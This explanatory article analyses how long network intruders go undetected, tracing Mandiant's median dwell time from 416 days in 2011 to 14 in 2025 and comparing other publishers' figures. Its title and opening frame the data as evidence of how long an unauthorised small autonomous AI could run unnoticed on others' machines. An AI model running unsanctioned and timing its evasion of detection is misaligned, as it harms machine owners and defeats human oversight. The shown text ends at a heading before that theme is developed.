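# How Long Network Intruders Stay Undetected: Dwell Times Since 2011 and What They Suggest About Small Autonomous AI

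## What is dwell time, and how is it measured?

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present in a computer network before anyone notices. Security firms use it to judge how well organisations detect break-ins, and it matters because an intruder with more time can read and copy more and prepare more damage. The best-known figures come from M-Trends, an annual report by the security firm Mandiant. The median it reports fell from 416 days for 2011 to 14 days for 2025. These figures also offer some evidence about how long a small AI system running without anyone's permission could go unnoticed on other people's machines.

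Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. The count stops at detection, even if the intruder is still inside. Barracuda's *Dwell time declining* (2024), a blog post by a seller of security products, defines it as the period in which the intruder keeps access, which can also end when the intruder gets what it came for and leaves. If a thief copies a customer database and leaves within a week, and the victim finds out a year later, the dwell time is a week by Barracuda's definition. It is a year by the measure in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2015* (2015), which runs from the earliest evidence of a compromise to its discovery, although the word "present" in the 2026 definition doesn't fit most of that year well.

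### Neighbouring intervals

Several other intervals begin at about the same moment as dwell time and are easy to confuse with it.

| Interval | Starts with | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First access to the network | The intruder moves to another machine inside it |
| Time to data theft (exfiltration) | First compromise | The first data leave the network |
| Dwell time | Earliest evidence of compromise | Somebody notices the intrusion |
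| Time to containment | First compromise | The victim has shut the intruder out or restored its systems |

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for exact times to discovery and data theft in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breach reports that follow a common vocabulary. Of its 1,795 incidents involving malware (hostile software) or hacking, only 150 had an exact time to discovery, and five had an exact time to data theft. Four incidents had both, and in all four the data was stolen before the intrusion was discovered. In one case from 2013, the theft happened after two days and the discovery after 15. In one from 2015, the theft happened after two months and the discovery after a year. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the comparison leaves out the defenders' successes, because a victim who stops an intruder before any theft has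 no theft time to report.

Intruders can do harm quickly. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024*, Kutscher (2024) put the average time that the firm's red teams need to reach their objectives at five to seven days. (A red team attacks a client's network with the client's consent, to test it.) An intruder with a dwell time of ten days can therefore achieve all their objectives before being detected.

An intrusion can also continue after it is discovered. The database's entry for the telecommunications company Nortel records a compromise in 2000, discovery after four years and containment after ten. By the database's definition, both periods run from the first compromise, so intruders may have kept some access for six years after Nortel knew about them. But contributors do not always follow the definition. The 2015 case has discovery after a year and containment after 15 days, which makes sense only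 if the contributor counted the 15 days from discovery.

### How investigators set the two dates

Investigators usually know the detection date because an employee's alarm, a call from the police or a ransom note left a record. The date is less clear when antivirus software quarantines a hostile file, since months may pass before anyone realises that a person put it there. Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2011 warned that a routine clean-up of this sort can obscure a larger incident. Investigators then have to judge whether dwell time ends at the quarantine or at the later realisation.

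Nobody watched the intruder come in, so investigators look for surviving traces and use the date of the oldest one as the start date. These traces include event logs (a computer's running record of logins and other activity), lists of scheduled tasks, the dates on files, and entries in the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. A search for malware alone could miss the oldest trace. At one technology company with 30,000 machines, Mandiant found 63 that intruders had compromised, and only 12 of those contained malware. The oldest trace might have been on any of the other 51, which Mandiant's investigators identified from leftovers such as registry entries from remote desktop sessions, abandoned scripts and remnants of malware in a Windows restore point.

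If the earliest traces of an intrusion are lost, it appears to have started later and the measured dwell time is too short. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 January and the victim discovers the intrusion on 1 October, 273 days later. According to Mandiant, many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If this victim does the same and no older trace survives elsewhere, the oldest evidence dates from 3 July and the investigator records a dwell time of 90 days.

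Intruders also destroy evidence on purpose. One suspected state-sponsored group in Mandiant's recent cases erased login records, changed the dates on files and deleted its programs from disk once they were running in memory. Changing file dates, which investigators call timestomping, can make the estimated dwell time too long rather than too short, because a hostile file with the same date as the legitimate system files around it looks older than the intrusion. File dates are therefore weak evidence unless another record confirms them.

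Even with complete records, dwell time depends on which event counts as the start of the intrusion. In September 2025, a group using the name CL0P, an extortion brand, sent demands to companies that ran Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software. Mandiant traced attempted break-ins back to July and successful ones to August. Counting from the first attempt makes the dwell time about a month longer than counting from the first success.

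A similar choice arises when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, as often happens before a ransomware attack. When Mandiant counts the malware used in ransomware cases, it leaves out the first group's work. If it dates those intrusions the same way, it measures dwell time only from the hand-off. This would make little difference to a typical case measured in whole days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gave the median gap between first access and hand-off as more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. But if an access sat unused for months before its sale, the dwell time would leave those months out.

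### Who notices, and with what tools

Mandiant sorts its cases by detection source, or how the victim first learned of the intrusion. Internal detection means the victim's own staff or security systems discovered it. External notification means an outsider, such as the police, a security company or a business partner, told the victim. Adversary notification means the attacker told the victim, usually with a ransom note. In 2025, internal detection accounted for 52 percent of cases, external notification for 34 percent and adversary notification for 14 percent. Mandiant's chart of detection sources since 2011 counts adversary notifications as external, so it shows 48 percent external for 2025.

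The meaning of a dwell time depends on who revealed the intrusion. A ransomware gang chooses when to announce itself, so a short dwell time may reflect the gang's schedule more than the victim's alertness. When an outsider alerts the victim, the dwell time depends on when that outsider found the evidence. Mandiant described one such case, in which an attacker logged in with valid credentials and a large American retailer lost millions of card numbers over three months. The retailer learned of the breach only when US authorities told it.

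Logs are the defenders' oldest tool, but they help only if a person or a program reads them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on laptops and servers and flags suspicious behaviour, such as an office program that suddenly starts collecting passwords. Conventional antivirus software looks mainly for known hostile files, so it is of little use against an intruder who works with stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools. An organisation without staff to answer alerts at night can buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside firm watches its systems continuously and acts on what it sees. An MDR alert is hard to classify under Mandiant's scheme because it comes from an outside company that works as part of the victim's own defence.

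Edge devices sit at a network's border and include routers, firewalls and the VPN appliances that let staff connect securely from outside. They usually cannot run EDR. They also have little storage, which, as Kutscher points out, often leaves investigators with few traces to examine. An intrusion on such a device therefore produces fewer alarms that could fix a detection date, and after it is detected, there is less evidence of when it began.

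### Kinds of intruder

Three kinds of intruder account for much of the variation in dwell time. An espionage group, often working for a state, has a strong reason to stay hidden because it wants a continuing supply of information and loses it when discovered. A ransomware gang locks the victim's data, and often steals a copy, to demand payment. It needs to stay hidden only until it is ready to lock the data. In 2025, the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion in 44 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated.

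Fraudulent insiders get access by being hired. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's recent cases were North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false or stolen identities and whose wages went to the North Korean state. Their accounts are genuine, and much of their activity is ordinary work. The start of their dwell time is also unclear, because one could count from the day they were hired or from their first misuse of access, which may be months later.

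Of the groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, 37 percent had unknown motives, 41 percent sought money, and 16 percent engaged in espionage. These are shares of groups, not of intrusions, so a group with fifty victims counts once.

### Median and mean

Dwell times vary widely, so the choice of average matters a great deal. If five intrusions lasted 3, 8, 12, 25 and 52 days, the median, which is the middle value when the cases are sorted, would be 12 days. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of cases, would be 100 / 5 = 20 days. If the longest intrusion had instead lasted 1,552 days, a little over four years, the median would still be 12 days, but the mean would rise to 1,600 / 5 = 320 days, longer than four of the five intrusions.

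Real data are skewed in the same way. The 150 publicly reported cases that Farhang and Grossklags analysed had a mean discovery time of 198 days, but victims discovered about 72 percent of them sooner than that. For 2014, Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 205 days and a maximum of 2,982 days, more than eight years. In a set of 100 cases, that one intrusion would contribute almost 30 days to the mean.

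The median describes a typical intrusion better than the average does because rare long intrusions barely affect it, but this also means it tells readers little about those long cases. If every intrusion in the slowest tenth lasted twice as long, the median would not change. The two measures are also easy to confuse. Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* described Mandiant's median of 101 days as an average. Mandiant also gives an "average" of 393 days for intrusions with a stealthy backdoor (a hidden means of access) called BRICKSTORM, which is not directly comparable to a median of 14 days.

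### What M-Trends draws on

Organisations hire Mandiant, an incident response firm, to investigate break-ins and remove intruders. Mandiant is now part of Google Cloud, but it belonged to the security company FireEye when SC Magazine reported that it had worked on the breaches at Sony Pictures, Anthem and JPMorgan Chase. Its M-Trends report, now 17 years old, draws on the firm's own case files instead of surveys, which SecurityWeek called the report's most interesting feature. The statistics cover what Mandiant calls targeted attack activity, so they leave out the many automated infections that no one hires an investigator to examine.

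The edition covering 2025 draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation, compared with the 450,000 that Google Cloud (2025) reported for the year before. Hours are a poor guide to the number of cases, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. Mandiant reports that 0.2 percent of its 2025 cases lasted five years or more. That figure must represent at least one case, so the total, allowing for rounding, must be more than 400. A sample of that size gives a fairly stable overall median, but subgroups are much smaller. Ransomware, for example, made up 13 percent of investigations.

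The oldest figure in the series, a median of 416 days for 2011, may not measure quite the same thing as the later ones. Mandiant's report on 2011 describes it as the time that attackers were present "before detection", but the heading of a graphic beside it refers to the time from the earliest evidence of compromise to "Mandiant's involvement". A victim learns of an intrusion before hiring an investigator, so the second period is longer. By the report on 2014, Mandiant had changed the graphic's label to "Discovery of Compromise". The table in *M-Trends 2026* lists the 416 days alongside later medians with no note of a change.

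If the 416 days were counted up to the date the victim hired Mandiant, the figure is too high by however long victims waited to call. The median for 2012 was 243 days, which is 173 days lower. The end point alone could explain that drop only if the typical victim knew about the intrusion for almost six months before hiring Mandiant. A delay of days or weeks seems far more likely, and would reduce the 416 days only slightly.

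## How far have measured dwell times fallen since 2011?

The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases fell to a low of 10 days in 2023 and has risen slightly since. The table gives the whole series by the year in which Mandiant investigated the intrusions, many of which had begun earlier.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Change from the year before | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | | May run to Mandiant's arrival instead of detection |
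| 2012 | 243 | −42% | |
| 2013 | 229 | −6% | |
| 2014 | 205 | −10% | |
| 2015 | 146 | −29% | |
| 2016 | 99 | −32% | |
| 2017 | 101 | +2% | October 2016 to September 2017 |
| 2018 | 78 | −23% | |
| 2019 | 56 | −28% | |
| 2020 | 24 | −57% | October 2019 to September 2020 |
| 2021 | 21 | −13% | 15 months, October 2020 to December 2021 |
| 2022 | 16 | −24% | |
| 2023 | 10 | −38% | |
| 2024 | 11 | +10% | Calendar year |
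| 2025 | 14 | +27% | Calendar year |

Ten of the fifteen medians come from Mandiant or its parent companies. Mandiant's report on 2011 gives the median of 416 days, and its report on 2014 gives the medians for 2013 and 2014. *M-Trends 2018* (Mandiant, 2018) gives those for 2016 and 2017. *M-Trends 2021* (Kutscher, 2021) gives the 24 days for 2020, and *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (Google Cloud, 2023) gives the 16 days for 2022. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives the medians for 2023 and 2024, and *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026) gives the 14 days for 2025.

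The other five come from press coverage of M-Trends. SecurityWeek reported the 243 days for 2012, and its *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* gives the medians for 2018, 2019 and 2021. For 2015, SANS Internet Storm Center's *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* quotes Mandiant's sentence giving the 146 days, and SC Media's *Cybercriminal's skills now on par with nation states* has the same number. ASIS International gave 149 days for that year, which is probably a mistake.

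### The size of the fall

The median dwell time fell by 317 days between 2011 and 2016 and by another 89 between 2016 and 2023. The second drop was proportionally larger, because the median fell to about a quarter of its starting value in the first period and to a tenth in the second. The largest proportional drop in a single year came in 2020, when the median went from 56 days to 24 and, as Kutscher pointed out, fell below a month for the first time.

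The starting year also makes a large difference. The median fell about thirtyfold from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days, but only about seventeenfold from the 243 days of 2012. There are reasons to prefer the later start, because there is doubt about where the 416 days end and 2011 was an unusual year for old intrusions. That year, Mandiant responded to a record number of break-ins discovered while a newly bought company was joining its parent's network. Buyers who check a company's machines before connecting them may find intruders that the company had missed for years. Mandiant did not publish separate dwell times for those cases, so their effect on the median is unknown. From 2012 to 2023, the median halved about every 2.4 years.

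The reporting periods also changed. Mandiant's reporting year ran from October to September for at least 2017 and 2020. The figure for 2021 covers 15 months, and the latest two cover calendar years. A longer period changes which cases are in the sample, but it does not in itself raise the median.

The SolarWinds attack shows how much this can matter. Intruders hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used network management program, and victims began to learn of it in December 2020. According to SecurityWeek, supply chain compromises, in which intruders reach a victim through its supplier, made up 17 percent of initial infections in the 2021 data, up from less than 1 percent the year before. SolarWinds accounted for 86 percent of those compromises, or about 15 percent of the sample. Its first cases count towards "2021" only because Mandiant's period began in October 2020. If Mandiant had used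 calendar years, they would have counted towards 2020, and the small drop from 24 to 21 days might have looked different.

### The claim of a first increase in 2024

The rise in median dwell time from 10 to 11 days in 2024 was the second in Mandiant's reports. The introduction to the 2018 edition gives the median as "up from 99 days in 2016 to 101 days in 2017", and Dark Reading reported that rise at the time. Washington Technology's *Mandiant M Trends Report*, a page offering M-Trends 2025 for download, wrongly describes the 2024 rise as the first since the reports began in 2010. The mistake is understandable, since Mandiant called the 101 days "essentially unchanged" elsewhere in the 2018 edition. The 2024 rise was proportionally larger, at 10 percent against 2 percent.

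The overall median barely changed in 2017, but regional medians moved more, and in opposite directions. In the Americas, the median fell from 99 days to 75.5, according to Security Intelligence's *Nearly Half of Organizations Targeted Again Within a Year*. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it rose to 175 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMEA Attack Dwell Time Hits 175 Days*. Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, was disappointed by the increase but also saw some good news in it, because his firm had found more intrusions that had been active for several hundred days. Finding them is an improvement, even though it raises the median.

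McKenzie's point follows from the fact that the series counts each intrusion in the year it is noticed. An intrusion that began in 2012 and went unnoticed until 2017 adds nothing to the figures for 2012 to 2016, then adds a very long case to the figure for 2017. If defenders suddenly became much better at finding old intrusions, the median could rise for a year or two before it fell. The median could also fall because defenders had stopped finding old intrusions. A change of a few days in either direction is little evidence about defence unless we know which cases caused it.

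Chance also affects the median. Mandiant's cases are not a random sample, but we can still estimate how much the median would vary across different sets of similar clients. This depends on the number of cases, which must be more than 400 for 2025. With exactly 400 cases ordered by dwell time, the usual 95 percent range for the median runs from about the 180th case to the 220th, or from the 45th percentile to the 55th. Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025* (2025), a secondary summary, reports that victims detected 45.1 percent of 2024 cases within one week.

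If that share is right, and Mandiant had about 400 cases in 2024, the lower end of the range is about seven days, compared with a reported median of 11. Even 1,600 cases would raise the lower end only to about nine days. Chance could therefore easily produce a rise from 10 to 11 days. It may also explain the rise from 11 to 14 days, if the sample is near the small end. That larger rise is somewhat harder to dismiss because Mandiant reported slightly fewer intrusions discovered within a week and more lasting between one week and six months, a shift it links to espionage and North Korean IT workers.

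### The long cases behind the median

The most detailed public figures on the spread of dwell times are for 2021, when the median was 21 days. In 20 percent of Mandiant's investigations that year, the dwell time was between 90 and 300 days, according to SecurityWeek. In another 8 percent it was more than a year and a half, and half of those cases exceeded 700 days. So at least 28 percent of the intruders had been inside for about three months or longer, far more than an organisation would have expected if it had planned around the median.

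These shares also set a minimum for the mean, which Mandiant did not report. Suppose that every long case lasted only the minimum for its group, and that all the other cases lasted no time at all. The mean would then be

0.20 × 90 + 0.04 × 548 + 0.04 × 700 = 68 days,

where 548 days is a year and a half. The true mean must be higher than that. If the cases between 90 and 300 days averaged 195 days, the middle of their band, the minimum would rise to 89 days.

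There is less information on the two latest years. Cybernexum's figure for 2024, 45.1 percent of cases detected within a week, is consistent with a median of 11 days. Together, they imply that only about 5 percent of cases ended between the seventh and the eleventh day. For ransomware cases alone, the share detected within a week was 56.5 percent. Short intrusions are thus very common, but few cases last just over a week, where the median lies. If a few percent of cases move from one side of the median to the other, it therefore shifts by several days.

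Some intrusions still last for years. The longest one that Mandiant investigated in 2013 had lasted six years and three months, according to SecurityWeek. At least one of Mandiant's 2025 cases had lasted five years or more, even though the median had fallen 94 percent since 2013.

Long dwell times are also the least accurate. Scott Runnells, a technical director at Mandiant, told SecurityWeek that gaps appear in the data as dwell time grows, because some of the more critical records expire. Records are much less likely to expire during a three-day intrusion, so the losses probably make the difference between short and long cases look smaller than it is.

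Dwell times also varied by region. For 2015, when the global median was 146 days, ASIS International reported a median of 520 days for the Asia-Pacific region and 469 days for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The global median could be that low only if the Americas had a median below 146 days and supplied a large share of the cases, so the early global series in effect describes mainly American victims. By 2023 much of the regional difference had disappeared. Cybersecurity Dive reported an Asia-Pacific median of 9 days, down from 33 in 2022 and slightly below the global median of 10. Such a large fall in one year may reflect a small regional sample as well as better detection.

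### Figures from other publishers

Other publishers give very different figures for roughly the same period. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the latest annual report from the British security company Sophos, gives a median of three days. A survey by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, found an average of two and a half weeks, according to ITPro's *Every hour ransomware goes undetected drastically increases its potential blast radius*. In IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, the mean time to identify a breach has often been more than 150 days.

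| Publisher | Figure | Type of average | Where the data come from | Events counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 3 days | Median | 661 response cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Incidents that its response teams handled |
| Mandiant | 14 days | Median | Its investigations in 2025, probably more than 400 | Targeted attacks |
| ExtraHop, as ITPro reported | About 17 days | "Average", type not given | Survey answers, 2026 | Intrusions that respondents knew about |
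| IBM | Often over 150 days | Mean | Interviews at organisations that had a breach | Breaches of data |

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* has traditionally grouped breaches by whether discovery took hours, days, months or longer. This shows the spread better than a single number would, but it provides no median to compare with Mandiant's.

Of the four publishers in the table, Sophos explains its method most fully. Its cases come from 70 countries and 34 industries, and it publishes a redacted version of the data. About 69 percent of the cases came from customers of its MDR service, and the rest from organisations that called in its incident response team. The median dwell time was two days for MDR customers and five days for incident response clients (six days in cases without ransomware). The five-day figure is more comparable to Mandiant's 14 days, because Mandiant's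 clients have also hired investigators for an incident.

Sophos's figures are also hard to compare over time because the mix of cases changed. In the four years when the company used incident response cases alone, ransomware made up 68 to 81 percent of them (Sophos, 2025). When the company added MDR cases, the share for 2024 dropped to 40 percent. Its two accounts of the latest figure also differ. The press release (Sophos, 2026) describes a decline to three days, while the full report describes a median that has "stabilized" at three days and then explains "this decrease". The clearest trend is in the incident response cases, where the median fell 29 percent in a year, from about seven days to five.

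The ExtraHop survey is the weakest of these sources. ITPro's account gives no sample size and does not explain how respondents worked out their answers. The companies polled reported an average of 3.5 ransomware incidents each a year, so an answer might describe the latest incident, the worst one or a rough impression of them all. The article presents the result as a sign that intruders are staying hidden for longer, but it gives no earlier average for comparison. It also reports Mandiant's rise from 10 to 11 days as a fall from 11 to 10.

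The survey's average is also surprisingly low if it is a mean. Respondents said that a small number of intruders had stayed for several months or years. If only 2 percent of the intrusions had lasted a year, they would have added more than seven days to the mean, leaving about ten days for all the other intrusions to add. Mandiant's 2021 cases had a median of 21 days and a mean of at least 68. Either ExtraHop's respondents had far fewer long intrusions than Mandiant's clients, or they left the long ones out, or the "average" is some kind of median.

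### How 3, 14 and more than 150 days can all be correct

One set of intrusions can produce all three figures. Suppose eleven intrusions last 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 14, 40, 150 and 500 days. A company that monitors all the victims reports the median, 3 days. The victims of the four shortest intrusions need no further help, so an outside investigator sees only the other seven and reports their median, 14 days. The intruders steal data only in the four longest intrusions, so a researcher who studies data breaches and uses the mean reports (14 + 40 + 150 + 500) / 4 = 176 days.

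The numbers are invented, but each step has a counterpart in the real reports. The first step is choosing which events to count. Sophos's data can include an intrusion that a monitoring service stops on the first day, which lowers the median, but a study of data breaches would exclude it because no data left the network. Sophos describes an MDR case in which an intruder sent three waves of fraudulent emails over about a week and reached more than a fifth of a company's employees. The MDR team stopped the attack early enough to leave the company nearly unharmed. If nobody had intervened, it might have become the sort of breach that IBM counts, with a much longer dwell time.

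Even the price of an investigation can change which incidents a firm sees. In the same report, Sophos recorded four times as many attempts at business email compromise, a fraud that uses a hijacked work mailbox, as in the year before. The company suspects the increase came from a change in its own service rather than in criminal activity. It had begun to offer its incident response team by the hour, so customers could afford to investigate small incidents that they might previously have ignored. Adding such cases can change the median dwell time even if each type of intrusion lasts as long as before.

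The firms also have different clients. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84 percent of Sophos's cases, and 56 percent of the organisations it helped had 250 employees or fewer. Mandiant's clients include many high-profile organisations, according to SecurityWeek. A state that wants defence plans or telephone records is more likely to break into Mandiant's clients, and espionage cases in Mandiant's 2025 data had a median dwell time of 122 days. The difference in clients probably explains part of the remaining gap between five days and 14. Measuring how much would require both firms' figures for clients of the same size and attacks of the same type.

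Much of the gap between Mandiant's and IBM's figures comes from the type of average used. In Mandiant's 2021 data, the mean was more than three times the median. A mean above 150 days can occur even when many victims notice quickly, as in the skewed breach reports that Farhang and Grossklags analysed. People misread that mean when they quote it as the time a typical company takes to notice an intruder.

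Another difference is what counts as one case. Mandiant counts investigations, but a single network can contain several intruders. Runnells told SecurityWeek that 25 percent of the targeted environments in the 2021 data had more than one distinct group inside. Some of these groups were partners, with one handing its access to another, and others were unrelated. Mandiant's investigators sometimes arrive to deal with a conspicuous cryptocurrency miner and find a quieter intruder as well. If the miner had been there for a week and the other intruder for two years, the investigation's dwell time would depend on which one Mandiant counts, or on whether it records two cases.

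Finally, lost records shorten measured dwell times. Sophos found that cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls kept their logs for only seven days by default and others for only 24 hours. The most common root cause, in 42 percent of Sophos's cases, was compromised credentials of unknown origin, some of which criminals may have obtained long before using them. Sophos also excluded incidents it could not clarify, which would remove long cases more often than short ones if old intrusions leave the poorest records. All of this makes the three-day figure more likely to be too low than too high.

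Mandiant's series is still the best evidence that dwell times in investigated cases have fallen, because one firm has published the same kind of average for 15 years. The drop from 243 days to 14 is far too large to come from changes in reporting period, rounding or chance. The current dwell time is much less certain. Five days is a reasonable figure for the smaller companies that call Sophos after an incident, and 14 days for the organisations that hire Mandiant. Neither firm has a random sample of all intrusions, so an average of their two figures would not be a reliable estimate for intrusions in general.

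Almost everyone who publishes these figures sells security products or services. Mandiant sells investigations, and its parent Google sells security software. Sophos sells the MDR service that has the shorter dwell times in its own report, and ExtraHop, IBM and Verizon have security businesses. These interests can bias the figures in either direction, because a long dwell time helps to sell monitoring to companies without it and a short one makes the seller's existing monitoring look good. Sophos presents its two-day median for MDR customers as evidence that continuous monitoring gives better results. But organisations that pay for monitoring may differ in other ways from those that call for help after an attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the service.

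A publisher's commercial interest can bias a survey more easily than it can bias case files. A survey's author chooses the questions and the possible answers, while investigators work out the dates in case files for a client who needs them to be right. The publisher still decides which cases to include and which medians to print, and outsiders can check those decisions only where the underlying data are public. Sophos's data are partly public.

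## Did the median fall because defenders improved or because attacks changed?

Defenders improved and attacks also changed. Organisations and the security firms they hire discover many intrusions sooner than they did in 2011. More intruders are now ransomware gangs, who end the dwell time by revealing themselves when they demand payment. The years 2019 to 2021 are the most useful for telling these causes apart, because the median fell from 56 days to 21 and Mandiant gave separate figures for ransomware.

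### How a change of mix lowers the median

Suppose an investigator handles nine cases in a year. Seven are quiet intrusions that last 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 days, and two are ransomware attacks that last 3 and 5 days. The median is 60 days. The next year, the investigator handles seven quiet intrusions of the same lengths and eight ransomware attacks, none longer than 5 days. The median falls to 5 days or less because the eighth of the 15 cases is now a ransomware attack, even though defenders found the quiet intrusions no sooner than before.

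This is a composition effect: the overall median changes only because the mix of cases does. Detecting it requires a separate median for each type of intrusion, which here shows that the median for quiet intrusions is 80 days in both years.

Ransomware grows from 22 to 53 percent of cases in this example. In Mandiant's investigations it has stayed between 13 and 25 percent since 2019, so the real effect on the median should be much smaller.

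| Year | Overall median (days) | Ransomware share | Ransomware median (days) | Share discovered by the victim | Median when the victim discovered it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 56 | 14% | – | 47% | – |
| 2020 | 24 | 25% | 5 | 59% | 12 |
| 2021 | 21 | 23% | 5 | – | 18 |
| 2022 | 16 | 18% | 9 | 37% | 13 |
| 2023 | 10 | 23% | 5 | 46% | 9 |
| 2024 | 11 | 21% | 6 | 43% | 10 |
| 2025 | 14 | 13% | – | 52% | 9 |

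The ransomware figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021), and the median for 2021 comes from its *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* (2022). TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) gives the ransomware share for 2021 and all the figures for 2022 and 2023. Google Cloud gives the ransomware share for 2024, and Cybernexum gives the median for that year. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the ransomware share and the victims' median for 2025. The remaining figures on victims' own discoveries come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* (2021), SecurityWeek, Kutscher and Mandiant.

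### How much of the fall came from ransomware

In 2020, the median dwell time was 5 days in ransomware cases and 45 days in all others. Ransomware's share of cases rose from 14 to 25 percent that year, and the overall median fell by 32 days. The larger share of ransomware cases could have caused some of that fall.

Of every 100 cases in 2020, 25 were ransomware and 75 were not. The median was 24 days, so 50 of the 100 lasted no longer than that. If those 50 include every ransomware case, they also include 25 of the 75 other cases, or one third. Half of the other cases lasted no longer than 45 days. With the 2019 mix of 14 ransomware cases and 86 others, and the same lengths within each type, the 50th shortest case overall would be the 36th shortest of the 86, or 42 percent of the way through them. That is about halfway between one third and one half, so the median should be about halfway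 between 24 and 45 days, or 35 days.

On this estimate, ransomware's larger share of cases explains about a third of the fall, 11 of the 32 days. However the cases were spread, the median with the old mix could not exceed 45 days, so the larger share explains at most 21 days. The rest of the fall must come from intrusions getting shorter within one or both types.

Intrusions that didn't involve ransomware got shorter. The median dwell time for 2019 was 56 days with ransomware included, so it was almost certainly higher without ransomware. The median excluding ransomware was 45 days in 2020 and 36 in 2021.

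The next fall in the overall median, from 24 days in 2020 to 16 in 2022, is even harder to attribute to ransomware. Ransomware's share of intrusions dropped from 25 to 18 percent in those two years, and its own median rose from 5 days to 9. Both changes should have raised the overall median, so other intrusions must have become shorter by enough to outweigh them.

In 2023, by contrast, ransomware became both more common and faster, and the overall median fell from 16 days to 10. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) quotes Mandiant's view that shorter dwell times were "likely driven by a larger proportion of ransomware incidents". The median for intrusions that victims discovered themselves also fell, from 13 days to 9. Part of that drop came from ransomware too, which victims discovered after a median of 6 days, down from 12, according to TechTarget.

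Cybernexum reports that 45.1 percent of all cases in 2024, and 56.5 percent of ransomware cases, were detected within a week. Of every 100 cases, 21 involved ransomware, and about 12 of those would have been detected within a week. That leaves about 33 of the other 79, or 42 percent. In 2020, by the estimate above, it took about 35 days for 42 percent of the non-ransomware cases to end. Cybernexum is a weak source, and its median for intrusions that victims discovered themselves differs by a day from the one Kutscher published. But its shares would have to be badly wrong to erase the difference between 7 days and 35.

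Ransomware explains even less of the fall before 2019. It made up 14 percent of cases in 2019. Even if those were the shortest 14 in every 100, the median of the other 86 would be about the 57th shortest case instead of the 50th, and that case is unlikely to have lasted anywhere near 243 days, the median in 2012. Other changes in the mix of attacks, such as a smaller share of espionage, could still have contributed to the early fall.

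Some dwell times outside ransomware are also short because attackers announced themselves, not because defences improved. In 2024, attackers told the victim in 49 percent of ransomware cases, according to *Google Report Warns Hackers Are Outpacing Enterprise Defences* (Quinn, 2025). Ransomware made up 21 percent of all investigations, so attackers revealed a ransomware intrusion in about 10 of every 100. They told the victim in 14 of every 100 investigations overall, which leaves about 4 without ransomware. The same calculation for 2025 gives 8. Many of these were probably extortion over stolen data. In one 2025 campaign, for example, criminals telephoned employees and tricked them into handing over access to company data, and the victims later received extortion notes. Mandiant's figures for cases without ransomware therefore combine quiet intrusions with a growing number that the intruders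 revealed.

### Who noticed the intrusion

Victims discovered 6 percent of intrusions themselves in Mandiant's 2011 cases and 52 percent in 2025. The increase is good evidence that organisations became better at watching their own networks, but it does little to explain the fall in dwell times after 2019, because the share had already reached 47 percent that year. The overall median still fell from 56 days in 2019 to 14 in 2025. It also kept falling between 2020 and 2022, when the share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves dropped from 59 to 37 percent.

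Some of that later fall came from outsiders warning victims sooner. In cases where an outsider told the victim, the median fell from 73 days in 2020 to 28 in 2021. SecurityWeek notes that these cases include extortion notes and attributes some of the fall to an increase in ransomware. But it also reports that ransomware's share of Mandiant's cases fell by two percentage points that year, so any effect from ransom notes would have to come from gangs more often being the first to tell the victim. Steven Stone of Mandiant told the trade press that more companies were working with outside security firms, and that those firms and government agencies often notified victims. Urgent Communications reports that he credited this for the faster detection of cases without ransomware, but thought the quick detection of ransomware might simply reflect when the malware was triggered.

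Meanwhile, the median dwell time for intrusions that victims discovered themselves rose from 12 days in 2020 to 18 in 2021. SecurityWeek suggests that attackers' ability to hide may have been improving faster than defenders' ability to find them. The rise could also reflect better searching, if victims who checked their networks after the SolarWinds news found intrusions they would otherwise have missed.

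For 2024, Kutscher gives three median dwell times: 5 days when the attacker told the victim, 10 when the victim discovered the intrusion, and 26 when another outsider told the victim. A median for "external" notification therefore depends on whether it includes ransom notes.

Two published medians for external notification in 2024 conflict, probably because they treat ransom notes differently. Kutscher gives 26 days, but Help Net Security gives 11 days for 2024 and 25 for 2025. If the 11 days include ransom notes, as the external share in Mandiant's long-run chart does, both 2024 figures can be right. Ransom-note cases had a median of 5 days, and combining them with the larger group of other external notifications, which had a median of 26, could give a median of 11. Help Net Security could instead have copied the overall median for 2024, which was also 11 days.

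The external median of 25 days for 2025 probably includes ransom notes as well. The 2024 figure that includes them is 11 days, so the external median would have more than doubled, which fits the three-day rise in the overall median. If the 2025 figure excluded ransom notes, the comparable 2024 figure would be 26 days. Outsiders and victims would then both have noticed intrusions a day sooner than in 2024, and victims would have discovered a larger share, so the overall rise would be surprising. The 26 days for 2024 and the 25 days for 2025 are therefore not good evidence of a small improvement.

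### Does monitoring shorten dwell time?

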